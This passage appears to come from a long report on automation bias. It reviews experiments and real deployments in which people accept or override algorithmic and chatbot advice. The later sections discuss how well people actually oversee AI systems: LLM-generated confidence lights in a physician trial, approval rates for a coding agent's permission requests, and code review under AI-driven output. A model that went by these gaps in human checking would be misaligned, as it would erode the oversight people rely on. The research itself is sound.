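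This criticism of the term "automation bias" seems right, but it matters less to a hospital. If physicians who have taken a course in evaluating AI still accept its errors, the hospital has a problem whether or not they would also accept a colleague's. The hospital would most like to know how these physicians would have done without ChatGPT, but the trial had no group that worked without it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues have since run another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, to test a remedy.

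In experiments published in 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave included participants who worked without AI. They used versions of a test whose questions have an attractive wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though adding up the prices shows that it must cost 5. Other participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

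Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of relying on their own intuition or reasoning.

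Comparison with the group without AI gives good evidence that the wrong answers did harm, and anyone could have checked those answers with simple arithmetic. "Surrender" may still be too strong a word for what participants did. Someone who has found a chatbot reliable on school mathematics has little reason to check its work, especially in an online study where a mistake has almost no consequences. If the chatbot had been right on more than three questions in eight, the gains would have outweighed the losses (at exactly three in eight they are equal, since 25 × 3 = 15 × 5). Participants who expected it to be right nearly always may have chosen reasonably, based on a false belief about this particular chatbot.

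### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The text described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

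They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be averse to it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew the most would rely on it appropriately. As predicted, the estimated probability of switching after AI advice rose from 20% for people with the least background in AI to 25% for those with more, then fell to 16% for those with the most.

But the experiment counted a switch the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so it shows who relied on the advice more, not who relied on it too much. Someone could read the 16% as appropriate reliance, as Horowitz and Kahn do, or as the strongest aversion in the sample. The participants were also bad at the task, getting 2.65 of five practice rounds right without time pressure, when guessing would have given 2.5. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and has good reason to take it if she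 believes the adviser is well tested.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured errors only for AI advice and only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. This partly addresses the baseline problem, because participants could have found out that the advice was wrong.

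| | Rounds counted | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after advice | All rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 1,592 and 516 easier rounds | 9.0% (143) | 3.9% (20) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated by a statistical model | 870 easier rounds with wrong AI advice, both groups together | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow right AI advice | 1,592 and 516 easier rounds | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |

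The two sets of figures for following wrong advice differ because they divide similar counts by different totals. The numbers of rounds, 1,592 and 516, are about what one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Including rounds with right advice, where nobody can follow wrong advice, roughly halves the rate. The model uses only rounds with wrong advice and also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Its figures better measure how often people accept a wrong recommendation, but they are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets.

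Even the model's figures include rounds in which wrong advice could not have misled anyone. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice contradicted a participant only if her first answer was right. If her first answer was wrong, the advice agreed with it and she had no reason to switch. In the practice rounds, the public were right 52% of the time and the cadets 77%. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, then when the advice was wrong, it would have overturned about 35% of the public's right answers (18.2 divided by 0.52) and 11% of the cadets' (8.3 divided by 0.77). The cadets' advantage would then be larger than in any of the published figures.

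The 45% for rejecting right advice is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that it was equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias. But if the advice was right in about half of the 1,592 rounds, the public's 718 rejections would amount to roughly 90% of the rounds with right advice. About half of the public's first answers should already have matched that advice, so 718 is too many to be rejections in the ordinary sense. The count seems to include cases where people kept a right answer that the AI had just confirmed. If so, the 45% is a poor measure of aversion, and comparing it with the 9.0% and 3.9% cannot show that people reject right advice more often than they accept wrong advice.

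The cadets' greater resistance to wrong advice seems real, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. Background in AI did not predict errors in their model, which is some evidence against the second explanation. The cadets may instead have been better at recognising aircraft. A participant who knows that her first answer is right has a reason to keep it that someone who guessed right lacks. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may not remove all of the difference in skill.

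The groups also differed in other ways. The public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. The cadets were volunteers from one course, fewer than half of those invited, and received a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues argue that general knowledge of AI had not changed enough in three years to affect the comparison, which is possible but hard to verify. Cadets deciding about pictures in a survey may also behave differently from officers in combat. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

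Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated, meaning that their trust matched the system's accuracy more closely. Their evidence is that cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Following the better-tested adviser is sensible for someone who has only the description to go on. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the adviser described as extensively tested was right no more often than the other. The experiment therefore could not test whether the cadets would recognise an adviser that was actually more reliable.

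Neither group switched significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst. This supports the point Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu made about the physicians in Pakistan. Much of what experiments record as automation bias may be a willingness to accept a confident answer from any source that seems competent.

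## What makes people check

Even if employers cannot stop people from accepting confident answers, they can try to help them catch more of the wrong ones. Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly by counting how many wrong recommendations people accept. That count can mislead because people who become suspicious of everything accept fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones, whereas a good remedy helps them tell the two apart.

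### Meeting failures during training

An operator who has only seen a system work may not take a warning about failures seriously. A trainer can make the warning more convincing by letting the system fail during practice. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this on 24 engineering students, using the spacecraft simulation in which participants must open each reading they want to see. The researchers warned all the students that the automated aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training. In the later test, the aid handled most of the 14 faults correctly but missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

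Of the students who had experienced failures in training, 18% overlooked the tenth fault, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning. At the next missed fault, the figures were 18% and 22%, so experiencing a single failure during the test apparently did more than the warning to make the second group check.

But 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. In training they had seen the aid miss faults but not give wrong diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same team, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. A benefits office that trains its officers on wrong refusals should therefore not expect them to notice wrong grants.

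An advantage of this narrow effect is that the students did not come to distrust everything the aid did. But those who had met failures did more work, opening about 19 readings a minute while no alarm was showing, compared with about 14 for the others. The groups were small, and the researchers did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses. Training may also give a false idea of how common failures are. An officer who meets a wrong grant in every fifth practice file may then read far too many grants in an office where one in 229 is wrong.

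### Warnings and orders to verify

It would be easier just to tell people to check. Skitka tried several ways of telling them in her second study for NASA, in which 144 students did the simulated flying task alone or in pairs. The computer again gave six wrong directives. She told some students that they could verify its directives and others that they must. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

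| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference, and students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive had no effect, perhaps because it appeared beside right and wrong directives alike and so could not help students tell which to check. A second crew member did not help either. None of these measures reduced omission errors. The explanation may also have made students slower to follow right directives, but Skitka counted errors only on events where the computer failed and so would not have detected this.

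Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Their conclusion is consistent with Skitka's finding that an explanation reduced the bias without eliminating it, and with the finding that physicians did worse with flawed ChatGPT advice despite a 20-hour course.

### Being held accountable

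People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to look for evidence before making it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported that participants made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported a similar pattern among people who felt accountable.

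The results for professional pilots are less clear. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference, perhaps because pilots already answer for their decisions every working day. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more, whatever the researchers had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise reports more verification and fewer errors among students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation. But careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, so these findings do not show that an employer can produce the same effect by demanding explanations.

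In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. The accountable students may have become better at recognising the aid's mistakes, or they may have paid less attention to it, which does little harm when an aid is wrong 40% of the time but would do more if the aid were more reliable.

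Whether people check also depends on what they have to account for. If a manager reprimands officers for wrong grants but never hears about wrong refusals, an unsure officer has a reason to refuse. A manager can avoid this by asking about the process instead: which documents the officer opened, and why she thought that was enough. These questions apply equally whether she accepted or rejected the recommendation. The manager must then also accept "I did not open the file, because grants are almost always right" as a good answer.

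### Answering first and other forcing steps

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts people's habits when they are making a decision and makes them think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

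Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to click a button to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

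| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | (no suggestion) | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, although participants still did much worse on those cases than people without AI. Over all cases, the steps brought almost no improvement. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% with a forcing step. This five-point loss nearly cancelled out the 19-point gain on cases where the AI was wrong, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. On these rough figures, forcing steps would lower total accuracy if the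 AI were wrong in fewer than about one case in five.

The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first, which takes the most work. Staff in the benefits office would have to read every file, including the grants that are not worth reading.

Participants rated the versions with forcing steps as more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the steps mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, only these people became significantly better at choosing both ingredients. People who enjoy effortful thinking less also became better at choosing which ingredient to remove.

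### Explanations that make checking cheap

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations are supposed to let the operator see where the system's reasoning went wrong, but Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely work through each one and treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

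Explanations can still help if they make checking easier than doing the task. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. When the maze was hard, marking the AI's proposed route reduced reliance on wrong answers, because checking whether a marked route crosses a wall is quicker than solving the maze. Fok and Weld argued from a review of such experiments that explanations help people outperform the AI only to the extent that they let people verify its answer. People also need an incentive to check, according to *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, published by Tech Policy Press. Users also seem more likely to defer to an output that is harder to corroborate, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

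If a benefits program explains a refusal only as "income too high", the officer has nothing to check. If the explanation gives the income on the March payslip (€2,100) and the limit (€1,800), and links to the payslip, she can check both numbers in a minute. She would still miss an error that lies elsewhere, such as a deduction the program should have made. The explanations in the meal experiment had this fault, since they gave the carbohydrate content and flavour of the proposed replacements, but the AI's mistake was to overlook an ingredient on the plate.

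Language models can explain their answers at length, which makes it more important to know whether readers check them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The other groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's first choice. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.

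| Format | Matched when the model was right | Matched when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, the largest gain of the three groups. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They also agreed with right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained mistakes (94%) than when it did not (91%), which suggests that few were checking the steps.

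Some of the gain may have come from better advice. The model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65% of cases. The step-by-step group still did better after statistical adjustment for these differences, but its advantage was not significant in the cases where all three versions of the model were equally right or wrong.

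The list of five produced the worst results, although it resembles the medical practice of considering alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. Reading a machine's alternatives may therefore be a poor substitute for having to think of one's own.

### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure could show an operator which recommendations need checking, if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. In one version of the meal experiment, participants who saw how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied did worse with uncertain predictions, so an accurate figure does not guarantee that people will use it well. A trial registered at UCSF is designed to test whether showing clinicians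 how uncertain a prediction is changes how they respond to misleading AI advice.

### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

In June 2026 Qazi and colleagues posted a preprint of a randomized trial that combined displayed confidence with a warning about accuracy. They call this combination a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI assessed six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of those recommendations.

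The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues when they opened a recommendation. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating of that recommendation, with a coloured light. To produce the rating, Qazi and colleagues prompted three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) for confidence scores on the recommendation and averaged them. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy were 85%, scores of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75% and produce a red light.

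Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the answers in much the same way as in the team's earlier trial with flawed ChatGPT advice. Qazi and colleagues report that the group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The effect is probably real, but it could be very small or quite large.

This score averages the three flawed recommendations with the three sound ones, so it does not show whether physicians became better at telling them apart. The average would be almost the same whether the nudge raised scores on the flawed cases by about 15 points and left the sound ones unchanged, or raised the flawed ones by 20 and lowered the sound ones by five. Because half the recommendations were wrong, simply making physicians more suspicious could have raised the score. The trial also tested both cues together, so it cannot show how much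 the coloured light added to the general warning.

The planted errors may also have been easier for the rating models to detect than the errors ChatGPT makes by itself. GPT-5.1 was rating altered versions of advice from the same model. If it had made the mistake itself, it might well have rated the recommendation highly, and the other two models might have made the same mistake. A green light could then appear beside a wrong diagnosis, giving the physician more reason to accept it.

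Red lights would also be less informative where errors are rarer than in the trial, in which half the recommendations were wrong. Suppose the light is red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, about 89% of red lights mark a real error. If 5% are wrong, only about 30% do, and physicians may learn to ignore the lights.

### Better choices or fewer acceptances

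The invented figures below show why it matters how a remedy works. An operator receives 1,000 recommendations, and 100 of them are wrong. She makes an error whenever she accepts a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 95% | 70% | 45 + 70 = 115 |
| General warning | 80% | 55% | 180 + 55 = 235 |
| Explanation that is quick to check | 95% | 30% | 45 + 30 = 75 |

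The general warning reduces acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same 15 points, and it doubles the total number of errors. It would look like a success in a study that counted only the cases where the advice was wrong. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, such a warning helps only where wrong recommendations outnumber right ones. In the benefits office, this is true of recommendations to refuse, 57% of which are wrong. If the warning were applied to the 916 recommendations to grant, officers would reject about 137 right ones and catch, on average, fewer than one of the four wrong ones.

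Of the remedies that researchers have tested, explanations that are quick to check seem most likely to improve people's choices, because they make it easier to tell whether a particular recommendation is right. A coloured light could do the same if it is usually red when the system is really wrong, but the trial used planted errors, so it cannot show whether this is the case. Practice with one kind of failure makes people check more for that kind, though it isn't known how much right advice they then reject. Forcing steps reduce the harm from wrong advice but also some of the benefit of right advice, so they suit systems that are often wrong. Accountability could help people tell right advice from wrong or could involve the same trade-off, depending on whether they answer for rejecting right advice as well as for accepting wrong advice. Orders to verify everything do little, and general warnings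 about accuracy don't help people tell which recommendation to doubt.

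## What operators do with deployed systems

Outside the laboratory nobody plants wrong recommendations, so it is harder to tell whether operators rely on a system too much. The easiest figure for an agency to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that operators change or reject. A low rate doesn't prove that operators aren't checking, though critics often say it does. Operators may also override very little because the system is nearly always right, or because disagreeing with it gets them into trouble.

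The override rate also doesn't show whether the overrides were right. As in the earlier example of 100 disagreements, two operators can override equally often, but one can improve on the system while the other does worse than if she had accepted every recommendation without checking it.

### Low override rates in Spain and Poland

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer more of it. An officer enters her answers to a series of questions, and the program returns a risk level between "no risk" and "extreme". According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers may raise the level, but a 2014 study found that they kept the program's result in 95% of cases. Officials gave the same figure in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then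 her husband killed her* (2024).

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm, because officers keep its risk score in 95% of cases. The conclusion may be true, but the figure is weak evidence for it. Officers record the answers used to calculate the score, so an officer who thinks a woman is in danger may already have conveyed that in the answers and have no reason to change the score.

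The outcomes are troubling but hard to interpret. The New York Times reports that about 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the victims (56%) had one of these two ratings. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what share of all women received them. If it was 80%, a woman with one of these ratings was about a third as likely to be killed as a woman with a higher one, and the program was separating the groups fairly well. Women with higher ratings also receive more protection. If the protection works, it prevents some of the harm that would have confirmed those ratings, which makes the program look less accurate than it is. To judge the officers, an investigator would have to find out what information they had in the 55 cases that the program lacked. The government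 announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), so these figures describe the earlier system.

In Poland, the rules discouraged overrides. From 2014, job centres put unemployed people into one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The research institute HIIG reports that 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Clerks who left a profile unchanged therefore did not necessarily trust it.

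The government had a reason for making it difficult for clerks to change profiles. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the algorithm's supporters presented it as a way to standardise assessments across the country, and clerks who changed profiles freely would have undone that. But standard treatment is an improvement only if the profiles suit the people assigned to them. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that restricted access to such algorithms makes their credibility hard to assess.

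Operators may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. The economist Albright studied bail decisions in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. If so, a judge may follow a recommendation without learning anything from it about the defendant.

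### A fault in Allegheny County's risk scores

Researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong to find out whether overrides help. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made this possible. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that searches administrative records and returns a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the screen labeled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

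Some of the data reached the program with errors, often as a zero where the records contained something else. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but where they differed, the researchers could see whether the workers had followed the wrong score.

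Workers often did not follow the program's wrong scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all the reports marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the fault had wrongly marked. Still, they had not ignored the program. They investigated 58% of the reports it would have marked as mandatory before it arrived, and 71% afterwards.

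Families' later contact with the county gives some support to the workers' judgement. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case. Among the investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened cases for more than half of those the program had underrated, and for 15% of the others. The evidence is imperfect because the social workers may have relied on the same records as the hotline staff, and because nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the reports that staff declined.

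The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated overrated reports about as often as correctly rated ones. A family whose report was wrongly marked as mandatory still had a 57% chance of an investigation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results partly to the workers' access to the call and the original records, which still showed the correct information. The workers had also learned the job before the program existed, so people hired later might not do as well. In effect, the fault created broken-leg cases, in which the operator can see a fact that the system has missed. But the researchers judged the workers mainly against the score the program should have produced, so the results are good evidence that people can notice when a program malfunctions but much weaker evidence that they can improve on one that is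 working properly.

### Hiring managers who overruled a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2015) studied a test that was working as designed. Fifteen companies used it to hire for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The jobs came with weeks of paid training, but many workers left quickly (the median stay was 99 days), so the researchers judged each hire mainly by how long the person stayed.

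An exception is counted each time a manager hires one applicant over another with a better colour. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow was hired over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The rate averaged 22% across the companies.

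Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays 6–7% shorter, even between managers at the same location. If managers had overruled the test only when they had useful information it lacked, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. Among workers whose output per hour was recorded, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

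Managers were not randomly assigned to make exceptions, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The data also omit job offers, so if every green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow, the records would show an exception that she never chose to make. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. They also compared red applicants hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over and hired later. The greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer. When yellows were hired ahead of greens, the difference was only 4% and could have been due to chance. The evidence of bad overrides is therefore clearest for the applicants the test rated worst.

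### Bail judges who overruled an algorithm

Bail judges' decisions are harder to evaluate. When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a new offence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city.

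Their method relies on the court having assigned cases almost at random to judges on the same shift. Because the judges saw similar defendants, the researchers could use the most lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if the others had released more people. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge's score would therefore differ from the algorithm's only if she disagreed with it about who was risky, not if she overrode it just because she preferred to release more people.

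The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Compared with the algorithm releasing the same number of defendants, their choices raised the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among those released by an average of 2.4 percentage points. That is roughly 750 more cases of misconduct among the approximately 31,400 people released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

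The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, though they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar defendants, so an override rate would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

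Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges beat the algorithm, but they had too few cases per judge to say reliably which ones, so their result doesn't mean that a court should let only the best six judges override it. They also assumed that judges should care only about misconduct before trial. The law in that city supports this assumption, and the results were similar when they counted only violent offences or only missed court dates.

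More public pressure doesn't seem to help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. The judges were presumably responding to the risk of releasing someone who would make the news. This kind of one-sided accountability also distorts decisions in a benefits office.

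The fault had removed facts from the score, but the hotline workers could still consult the call and the full records. The bail judges mostly decided from a short report before a hearing of less than five minutes. The report contained everything the algorithm used and some facts it didn't, but considering those extra facts made most judges' decisions worse. An office should therefore ask what its operators can see that the system can't, and whether they have shown that they can use that information well.

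### Horizon and Robodebt

Sometimes operators have little say in whether to accept a system's output. From 1999, the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office required the sub-postmaster who ran it to make up the difference. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in the software could cause it to report shortfalls that did not exist.

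Investigators, prosecutors and courts treated shortfalls shown by the Post Office's Horizon system as missing money, even though many sub-postmasters had repeatedly telephoned the helpline to say that the figures were wrong. Fujitsu kept records of known faults, and in July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence without disclosing faults he knew about.

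Automation bias is a poor explanation for the Post Office's conduct over so many years, although some investigators may sincerely have believed Horizon, especially early on, and English courts presumed that computers worked properly. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) concluded that some senior employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data were always accurate. An investigator who doubted the figures would have had to contradict her employer's official position, and training her to be more sceptical would not have changed that position.

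In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government removed most of the checking. Before 2015, an officer who found a mismatch between tax records and a person's reported income could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department told the person to explain the mismatch, and if they could not, it calculated a debt from averaged income. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

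The department already had strong contrary evidence, because many of these people had reported their earnings every fortnight. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. Tribunal members ruled against such debts from 2017, but the government neither appealed nor stopped raising them. Some staff also saw the problem, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was claiming money people did not owe.

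Those in charge are more clearly responsible here than in the Horizon case. The scheme saved money because officers no longer obtained the payslips, so checking the merits of each case would have defeated its purpose. Ministers and officials who described the debts as the product of routine data-matching also made the policy look like a technical process, much as happens in agency laundering.

### Two accounts of Lavender

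The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Researchers have no comparable inquiry into its use, but in April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Some of them said they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender selected, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The military disputed this account, describing the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently.

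Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later investigation by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they argue that the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders would accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this point briefly, in a footnote, so it does not settle the matter.

The minimum rating commanders set can matter more than the time an analyst spends on each case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system rates how likely each person is to be a fighter. If commanders require a rating of at least 90, it lists 1,000 people, 50 of them civilians. If they lower the requirement to 70, it lists 5,000 people, 750 of them civilians. An analyst who spends an hour on each name may still approve most of the 750 if a rating of 70 is enough under the rules, because she is checking whether each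 case meets that standard, and it does.

The two accounts disagree about how long the checks took, but less about who was responsible. The officers in the first account also said their superiors had authorised them to adopt Lavender's lists without examining why each person was on them. If so, the short checks resulted partly from an order. Either way, describing the result simply as automation bias among analysts would be misleading.

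### Approving what software agents do

Programmers who use software agents may face hundreds of recommendations a day. Anthropic said in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission to act. As with VioGén, the figure doesn't show how carefully users checked the requests. If one proposed command in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer who caught every harmful command and refused nothing else would still approve 99.9% of commands.

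Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that users supervise an AI agent differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble, which could be a sensible use of their attention. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

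Companies usually check code again before adding it to their products. A programmer submits a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The developers reached the target ten months later.

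| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged (accepted into the product) | 91% | 85% |
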